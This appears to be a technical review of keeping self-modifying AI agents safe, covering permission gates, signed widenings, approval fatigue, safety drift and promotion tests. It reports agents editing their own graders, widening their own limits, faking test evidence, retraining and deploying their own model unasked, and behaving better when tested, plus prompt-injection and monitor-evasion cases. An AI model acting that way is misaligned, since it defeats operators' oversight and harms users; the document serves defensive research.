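The first term is the chance that the verifier misses a forbidden effect at least once. The second is the chance that an action gets around the gate through a software flaw, and the third is the chance that someone substitutes a different commitment without changing the digest. The bound follows because an executed action must have passed the gate, so it can exceed the ceiling only through one of these three failures. The probability that at least one occurs is no greater than the sum of the three terms.

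No term depends on what the agent has learned. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs may propose more forbidden actions or become too cautious to do its work, but its proposals still go through the same gate. But the first term grows with the number of checks. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves a forbidden action in one of every 100,000 tool calls, and the maintenance agent makes 300 calls a night. If such errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 67%.

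A related theorem covers new skills. An agent may be allowed to read a secret and to send data over the network, but not to send the secret over the network. A gate that checked each step separately would allow both steps, and so the leak. The verifier therefore has to treat the flow of secret data to the network as a separate effect. The agent can then combine skills freely without exceeding the ceiling.

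The commitment can also change. Qin and colleagues count a change as a widening unless the new ceiling lies within the old one and the new verifier is at least as strict. The system accepts a widening only if the operator signs a statement containing the old digest, both versions of the commitment, a reason, the time and a number used only once. Their theorem says that the agent can widen its authority only by forging a signature, finding two commitments with the same digest or bypassing the software. Each of these is unlikely if the cryptography is sound and the software is correct. But an agent that could use the operator's key, or persuade the operator to sign, could get a valid signature without forging one.

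### How the gate performed

Qin and colleagues tested the gate on software repair tasks with two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The agents received repeated messages that a check was still failing. Without the gate, Mistral proposed a forbidden edit in 27% of runs and Qwen in 31%. Most of these proposals came from a few tasks. On each model's hardest task, the agent tried to edit the file that graded it in all 12 runs.

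With the gate, no forbidden edit went through. On one task, Qwen found a legitimate fix in all 12 runs with the gate, compared with 9 of 12 without it. On the hardest tasks, neither model found a legitimate fix with or without the gate.

If the verifier reads effects correctly, the gate's design guarantees the zero, so testing the verifier is more informative. Qin and colleagues tried 32 times to get a forbidden effect past increasingly strong monitors.

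| What the monitor examines | Share of forbidden effects wrongly approved |
|---|---|
| The action's name or stated purpose | 0.75 |
| Telltale words in the action | 0.50 |
| The file that the action would affect, worked out beforehand | 0.25 |
| That file, and every file the program opens as it runs | 0.00 |

This supports judging actions by their effects, but it doesn't establish an error rate of zero. Even if the 32 attempts had been a random sample of real attacks, the true rate could be as high as 9%. The strongest monitor also detects only files opened inside the monitored process. The maintenance agent's shell starts other programs, which would need a wider monitor. Kernel rules such as Landlock's apply to those programs too, so the operator can use these rules to enforce at least the limits on writing.

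The agents also drew up general principles from their refusals, and these reduced forbidden proposals in a separate test. But records with the reasons scrambled worked at least as well, which suggests that the models had become more cautious in general rather than learned the operator's rule. In another test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose no forbidden actions, with or without such help. Stronger models can still need a gate, however, because GPT-5.6 Luna widened its own limits in about a third of Hossain and Mahmud's requests.

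### What the gate can't read

No verifier can correctly predict the effects of every program. A program might change the policy file only after a long calculation finishes, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary calculation will finish. A verifier can stay safe by refusing everything it can't analyse, but then it would refuse much of a coding agent's work. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and measured their verifier only on a restricted set of actions. A monitor that watches the program run doesn't need to predict which files it will open, but it still has to recognise what each operation means.

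Memory poses a different problem, because adding a sentence to a notes file has no forbidden effect. The gate allows both true and false notes about the dependency check, since either is a permitted write to a permitted file.

Qin and colleagues' theorem partly addresses this objection, because every later action still has to pass the gate. The false note could change what the agent tries to do, but not its permissions.

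But the gate doesn't stop harm within the ceiling. The agent that Wang and colleagues tricked into issuing refunds already had permission to issue them. To prevent such refunds, the operator would have to lower the ceiling, for instance by requiring approval for refunds above a certain amount.

A series of permitted steps can also produce a forbidden result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, so nothing in the final request looks wrong.

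Their monitor records which files went into each new file, so the report keeps its link to the raw invoices. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For one agent, letting the monitor block actions as well reduced the share of runs with unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. Qin and colleagues' theorem requires a verifier to recognise combined effects of this kind, and the remaining 5.0% shows that a working monitor can still miss some.

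### When people approve everything

A widening needs the operator's signature, so its safety depends on how carefully the operator reads the proposal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of everyday permission prompts. That is discouraging, but most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

Anthropic tested this more directly by showing 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each, in place of a normal request, partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but the decline fits what other researchers call approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission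 decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. A broker should therefore never approve a request automatically because twenty earlier ones were approved.

Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Having a person check everything the classifier let through added little protection here, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

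Giving reviewers fewer and better requests should help more than adding a second tired reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect files. Hossain and colleagues tested what reviewers need to see by asking 80 volunteers to judge 960 requests, half of them unsafe.

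| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging that information around the consequence brought a further gain, but it could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

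For the maintenance agent, the broker could show the operator the old and new settings with its own one-sentence summary of what the change would allow, such as "the agent could install any package without asking". The operator would see such a request perhaps twice a month, because changes that tighten the rules don't need a signature and ordinary notes don't go through the broker. Requiring approval for every note would bring back the fatigue, and in Wang and colleagues' test it stopped nearly all legitimate updates. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, which suggests that people engage more with an occasional, substantial proposal than with a stream of commands. But they may reject plans for being poor rather than dangerous, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a hidden expansion of the agent's permissions.

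### How small errors add up

Suppose the process wrongly accepts a widening with probability $p$ in each generation, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such error in $n$ generations is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

| Generations | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |
| 365 | 97.4% | 30.6% |

A process that is right 99% of the time would probably fail within seven months of nightly runs. Keeping the total risk over 200 generations below 5% would require an error rate of about one in 3,900 per generation.

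One remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the agent goes on changing. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit on the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, then divide that allowance among all future decisions. For a total of 5%, for example, decision $k$ could have an allowance of

$$\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

These allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many decisions follow. The first decision gets 2.5%, the tenth about 0.045% and the two-hundredth about one in 800,000. Later changes therefore need far more testing, and the process will reject more good ones. The method also needs a valid statistical test for each change, so it works better for measurable claims, such as a higher test score, than for judging whether a reworded rule grants new authority.

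For permissions, the operator can reduce the number of risky decisions instead. If the broker reliably recognises tightenings and the agent proposes two widenings a month, 200 nights involve only about 13 risky decisions. If each has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 12%, compared with 87% for 200 such decisions. Permissions could also expire after 60 days unless the operator renews them. About four would then be in force at any time, and the chance that at least one of them was a mistake would be about 4%.

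These calculations assume that the agent doesn't keep trying. If a reviewer approves 24.2% of unsafe requests, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts at the same widening succeeds is about 56%. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for other routes after a refusal, so the broker should group similar proposals and show the operator the earlier refusals.

A rule can also erode through several edits, none of which looks like a widening on its own. Suppose the rule "ask before adding a production dependency" becomes "ask before adding a major production dependency", and a month later gains the words "unless a ticket requests it". Each edit could pass as a clarification, but together they remove most of the rule. The broker should therefore show the operator both the latest edit and a comparison of the proposed version with the last version a person reviewed in full.

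## Testing whether the goals survive when the files are unchanged

Suppose the broker has turned away every bad edit for a year, and the maintenance agent's frozen files all still match their digests. The agent may nevertheless behave differently from the one the operator approved, because those files are only part of what shapes its conduct. It could change in several ways:

- Its memory fills with notes about quick fixes that went through, and later runs copy them.
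- It reuses a script from one job on another, where the script exposes customer data.
- It reorders its own work, for instance by drafting three patches and keeping the longest.
- Somebody retrains or replaces the model's weights, which may not be on the manifest.
- The measure of success shifts. If the operator also counts closed tickets, the agent may learn to close hard ones as "cannot reproduce" while the acceptance tests stay the same.

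All of this can happen without an attacker or a forbidden write. Comparing component digests won't reveal it, so the operator has to test what the agent does.

### Better scores, fewer refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested the safety of several published self-improving agents before and after the improvement. The tests covered improvement through memory, workflow, tools and the model's weights.

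In the memory test, a coding agent worked through a public set of software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. In the workflow test, an optimiser spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's steps to raise its score on programming exercises. Both agents then received requests for harmful code. The last column shows the results after the researchers added a cautionary instruction.

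| What changed | Task score, before and after | Refusals before | Refusals after | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 46.0%, 60.0% | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 81.6%, 93.3% | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

An operator who watched only the task scores would have promoted both agents. The new workflow generated three answers and picked one, which looked harmless. But the picking step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a request for malware could be the one with working code.

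The memory instruction told the agent to treat its records as references, not rules. It didn't measurably reduce performance, and the agent still solved 60% of a sample of 50 bugs. The workflow instruction told the picking step to avoid harmful answers. Shao and colleagues could write it only because they had already identified that step as the cause, and an operator wouldn't know this in advance.

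Memory also changed what agents aimed for. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a shortcut had earned high ratings. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the history, but with it they did so in 71.8% of cases on average, or 51.4% with a cautionary instruction. Some issued refunds to customers who had only asked about the exchange policy. The histories were deliberately misleading, so these rates show how strongly such histories can influence an agent, not how often they arise.

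In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own history over 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until it deteriorated suddenly at round 60, so a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The logs showed that shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

For tools, Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. For example, a model might write a program to unpack an ordinary archive, then be given an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The researchers also hid malicious code in popular public projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The highest refusal rate among six models was 7.3%. Asking that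 model to assess safety first raised its rate to 69.0%, the largest improvement from any prompt tested.

Shao and colleagues studied models retrained by writing their own coding problems and learning from solving them. Every model they tested became less safe, although they found nothing explicitly unsafe in the training data. Further training on 1,000 safety examples raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before the self-training.

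Shao and colleagues' results give an operator little reason to expect a sentence in the instruction file to undo the drift, though the models they tested were from 2025 and newer ones may do better.

### Harmless experience can make an agent less safe

Longer prompts can make models less reliable, so the memory results might have come from the length of the added text rather than its content. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). Their agents collected experience only from harmless tasks, such as using websites or moving household objects in a simulation. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, without changing the weights at any point.

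In the first set of trials, the agents learned from a fixed collection of tasks before the safety tests. All seven models became more likely to carry out harmful tasks on all three benchmarks. In the second set, the agents kept learning as they worked. As a control, Zhao and colleagues removed the retrieved experience and lengthened the system instructions to fill the same space. The table gives results for 100 harmful browser tasks.

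| Model | Harmful tasks carried out at first | With experience | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Claude's difference of five tasks in 100 could easily be chance, but the pattern across models is hard to explain by chance. Length explains little of the pattern. Retrieving more records at a time also made the agents less safe, although each record was harmless.

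Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the records responsible described how to complete a task and gave no examples of when to stop. In a minority of cases, experience had only fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it would previously have botched. These cases made up 18% to 39% of the changes on the household tasks, depending on the model. Part of the measured decline in safety therefore reflects greater competence, though the harm would be just as real.

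None of the models returned to its original level of safety. In one run of more than 800 steps, the share of harmful tasks that Qwen3-32B carried out rose from about 52% to just over 55%. With 657 test cases, a rise of that size could be due to chance, so the run is better evidence that safety doesn't recover by itself than that it keeps falling.

One remedy is to let the agent remember its refusals too. When Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the experience and kept only refusals from them, harmful behaviour rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. If the maintenance agent's notes mostly recorded refusals, it might start declining ordinary tickets. A safety test therefore needs harmless tasks as well, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would pass.

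### An agent that retrained its successors

The maintenance agent can't change its model because the vendor holds the weights. A company that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have that protection. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment on such a system, in which one model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained.

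The application was supposed to translate plain requests into an invented query language, and at first it got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix the system. The instructions didn't mention training, changing weights or deployment, but the agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the deployment path. It traced the fault to the shared model, retrained it and deployed the new version, so future runs of the agent would use it too.

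Agents proposed retraining more often when they had training tools and weights available, and less often when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models sometimes proposed it without a hint in the task or the repository, but were less reliable at completing the whole process. In further trials, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned earlier. A retrained model could also memorize sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source.

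None of this required changing a written rule. If the manifest listed the weights, the launcher would detect the replacement, but nobody could tell from the new digest which refusals the model had lost. Irregular concludes that controls should cover both whether an agent may change the model and how the changed model is evaluated. The first is easier for the operator, who can keep weights and training tools away from an agent whose job is to fix software.

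Other researchers deliberately let agents edit their own weights. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters spends four nights changing one block of its weights. The next day, the researchers compare it with its unchanged self on the same household tasks, with the same random starting conditions. Over 48 attempts at a task, the edited agent wastes 145 fewer steps. A smaller model edits itself without asking for a test, and its apparent gain disappears when the researchers try to confirm it. The paired comparison is a sound way to measure a change, but wasted steps measure only efficiency. An agent could become more efficient and also stop refusing something it used to refuse.

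### From proofs to benchmark scores

Computer scientists first approached self-modification by requiring proof. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is more useful than staying as it is and continuing to search for other proofs. Wu and colleagues note that uncertainty doesn't rule this out, since the proof can be about probabilities. However, it is difficult to model a complex learning system accurately enough and then find a proof. Even a valid proof would cover only the stated measure of usefulness, so a machine told to maximise closed tickets could prove that closing them dishonestly was an improvement.

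Proof runs into a deeper difficulty when an agent hands over to a successor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes how Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied a sequence of agents, each of which must prove that creating the next one will meet a goal. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system $T$, and its successor will use $T$ too, acting only when it can prove that an action is safe. To approve the successor in general, the agent has to show that whatever $T$ proves is true. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The agent then needs $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$ the successor might rely on. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that

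$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". The agent can therefore give this assurance only for statements it can already prove. If it gave the assurance for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

An agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but if this were repeated, each generation would reason less well than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which the agents' reasoning power never falls below a set level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics that avoid the obstacle by changing the rules for knowledge and belief. These results concern agents that act on formal proofs, and nobody has such a proof, in any logic,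 for a language model that edits code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) replaced proof with evidence from benchmarks. It changes a coding agent's own program, tests the new version and uses the scores to guide further changes. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, which edits itself in a similar way, raised its score from 17% to 53% on a sample of software bugs. But an error in the scorer can lead to a bad change, just as an error in a proof would. According to the tianpan.co blog post *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes faked evidence of successful testing and removed markers meant to catch fabrication.

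*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that its successor, Hyperagents, makes even the procedure that proposes changes editable. The agent can therefore improve more, but the operator also has more to protect. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports a flaw in how Hyperagents set up some coding tests. The hidden tests and solutions weren't among the current files, but the repository's version history was still in the agent's container. The remedy was to remove the history.

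*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the agent not to modify tests or the evaluation system. Like any written rule, this works only if the model follows it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A scorer on a machine the agent can't reach is protected even if the agent ignores the rule.

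A scorer can reward the wrong thing even if no one has tampered with it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) derives a result in which the system never modifies its goals, but the true score still falls because the measured score is only a proxy for it.

### A promotion test for the maintenance agent

A promotion test decides whether the agent's latest state may become the starting point for later runs. A broker approves particular file changes, whereas this test examines the whole agent, including notes that needed no approval. For the maintenance agent, it could work as follows:

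1. The operator saves generation zero, which consists of the approved files, the memory as first reviewed, the tools and the model version.
2. A separate account holds the test cases and the scorer on another machine. Imitation services stand in for the package registry, the ticket queue and the release system, so a harmful action does no damage.
3. Before each test, the operator fixes the number of cases, the pass mark and the exact versions to compare.
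4. Generation zero, the parent (the last promoted version) and the candidate all face the same cases. Each case starts from a fresh copy with learning switched off, so one case can't teach the agent how to pass the next.
5. The scorer examines what each version did in the imitation services and ignores what it reported doing.
6. The operator promotes the candidate only if it meets a fixed minimum and isn't worse than either generation zero or the parent by more than a set margin.

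The candidate needs its full memory loaded, as on an ordinary night, because Zhao and colleagues found that the amount of experience matters. The agent should learn only whether it passed. If it receives the failed cases with explanations, its next version may remember the answers, and the cases will no longer be hidden.

The test cases should give the agent a reason to break its rules. One ticket could be easiest to finish by adding a production dependency, to test whether the agent asks first. In another, weakening an acceptance test could be the quickest way to get a passing build. Others could contain a planted waiver or an urgent request to change the payments service at the end of a quarter. The set should also include ordinary tickets, to check whether the agent has become too cautious to do its job.

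*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison using personal assistants that could revise their own instructions, memory or tools. The assistants learned from everyday tasks, with no attacker involved. The researchers then switched off learning and compared each assistant with a copy that had never changed. The changed assistants completed 47.2% of the later tasks, against 35.7% for the unchanged copies, but they failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged copies failed none.

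That contrast overstates the usual risk, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which only the changed assistant failed. Across all the versions of the tasks they tried, the changed assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). This smaller gap is a better guide to the usual risk, although these tasks also came from a search for failures. One fault they found, which a task score would hardly reflect, was a tool that made removing private details optional when it should have been the default.

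The test also needs a fixed minimum because, as the unchanged assistants' 24% shows, an agent can be no worse than generation zero and still be unsafe.

A new skill, workflow or model version should pass the test before it is deployed. Memory changes every night, so testing it weekly is more practical, and the tool restrictions have to limit any harm between tests. If a version fails because of its notes, the operator can restore the memory from the last version that passed.

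The operator has to approve a new baseline when a rule change gives some old cases a new correct answer, or when the vendor withdraws the original model and nobody can run generation zero again. The operator should keep the original scores and test the new baseline against the same minimum. Otherwise each new baseline could be slightly worse than the one before.

### What a perfect score allows

Suppose the candidate passes 100 safety cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were 3%, the chance of such a result would be

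$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.048,$$

or just under 5%. A perfect score on 100 independent cases therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. If the maintenance agent met one comparable situation a night, a 3% rate would mean about 11 failures a year.

With $n$ cases and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, so it takes 300 cases to get down to 1%. The cases also have to differ, because a hundred rewordings of one ticket mostly test the same decision.

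Comparing each generation only with its parent creates another problem. Suppose generation zero follows the rules in 95% of cases, and the operator tolerates a loss of one percentage point per generation, since so small a change could be noise. After 30 generations, the score could be

$$95 - 30 \times 1 = 65\%,$$

with every generation having passed. Medical researchers who study updates to prediction models call this "bio-creep", as Wu and colleagues explain. If the operator also allows a total loss of no more than three points from generation zero, the fourth such step fails.

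Comparing with generation zero also makes the loss easier to detect. Let $\mu$ be the true difference between two versions' pass rates, $\alpha$ the accepted chance of a false alarm and $\beta$ the accepted chance of missing the difference. A bound that Wu and colleagues use for confirming improvements works equally well for declines. A suitable test needs no more than about

$$n = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

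cases. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 20\%$, that gives about 180,000 cases for a difference of one point and 1,800 for a difference of ten. The bound is cautious, and other tests often need far fewer cases, but the ratio is instructive. A one-point step from parent to child is practically invisible, while ten such steps measured from generation zero are within reach of a determined operator.

Giving both versions the same cases helps further, because only the cases on which they differ bear on which is worse. Suppose generation zero passes 285 of 300 cases and the candidate passes 276. The candidate fails 12 cases that generation zero passed, and passes 3 that it failed. If the two were equally good, each of these 15 differences would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the chance of at least 12 going against the candidate would be

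$$\frac{455 + 105 + 15 + 1}{2^{15}} \approx 1.8\%.$$

A drop from 95% to 92% is small, but here it is fairly good evidence of a decline. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so a careful operator would also rerun the cases on which the versions differed.

Retesting a rejected candidate makes a later pass less reliable. If a bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Wu and colleagues therefore count every attempt started, including failed and interrupted ones, and don't let a restart reset the count. The record of attempts, the test cases and the scorer all have to be out of the agent's reach.

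### Conduct that the cases don't reveal

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as at work. A model may notice signs of a test, such as an imitation service with too little history or a ticket written to tempt it, and behave better. More cases of the same kind won't correct this, because they would have the same bias. The operator can make the test harder to recognise by basing cases on old tickets and using the normal harness, and can compare the results with logs of real nights. If the agent always asks about dependencies in tests but seldom does at work, the test results aren't a good guide. Even if the results match the logs, the agent may still behave differently in situations the logs don't cover.

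A promotion test would also miss an instruction that depends on a rare trigger word, like the one Su and colleagues planted, unless a test case contained that word. Other problems take several nights to develop, such as a note that does no harm until a second note builds on it. Starting every case from a fresh copy keeps the results comparable but hides these slower failures, so some cases should run for several simulated nights with learning switched on.

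Monitoring real runs can catch some of the remaining problems. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of unresolved risk. On one model, it flagged 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when the assistant had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools. The reasoning could look harmless in those cases because the fault was in the tool's code. The operator can find such a fault only by reviewing the code or checking what the tool did.
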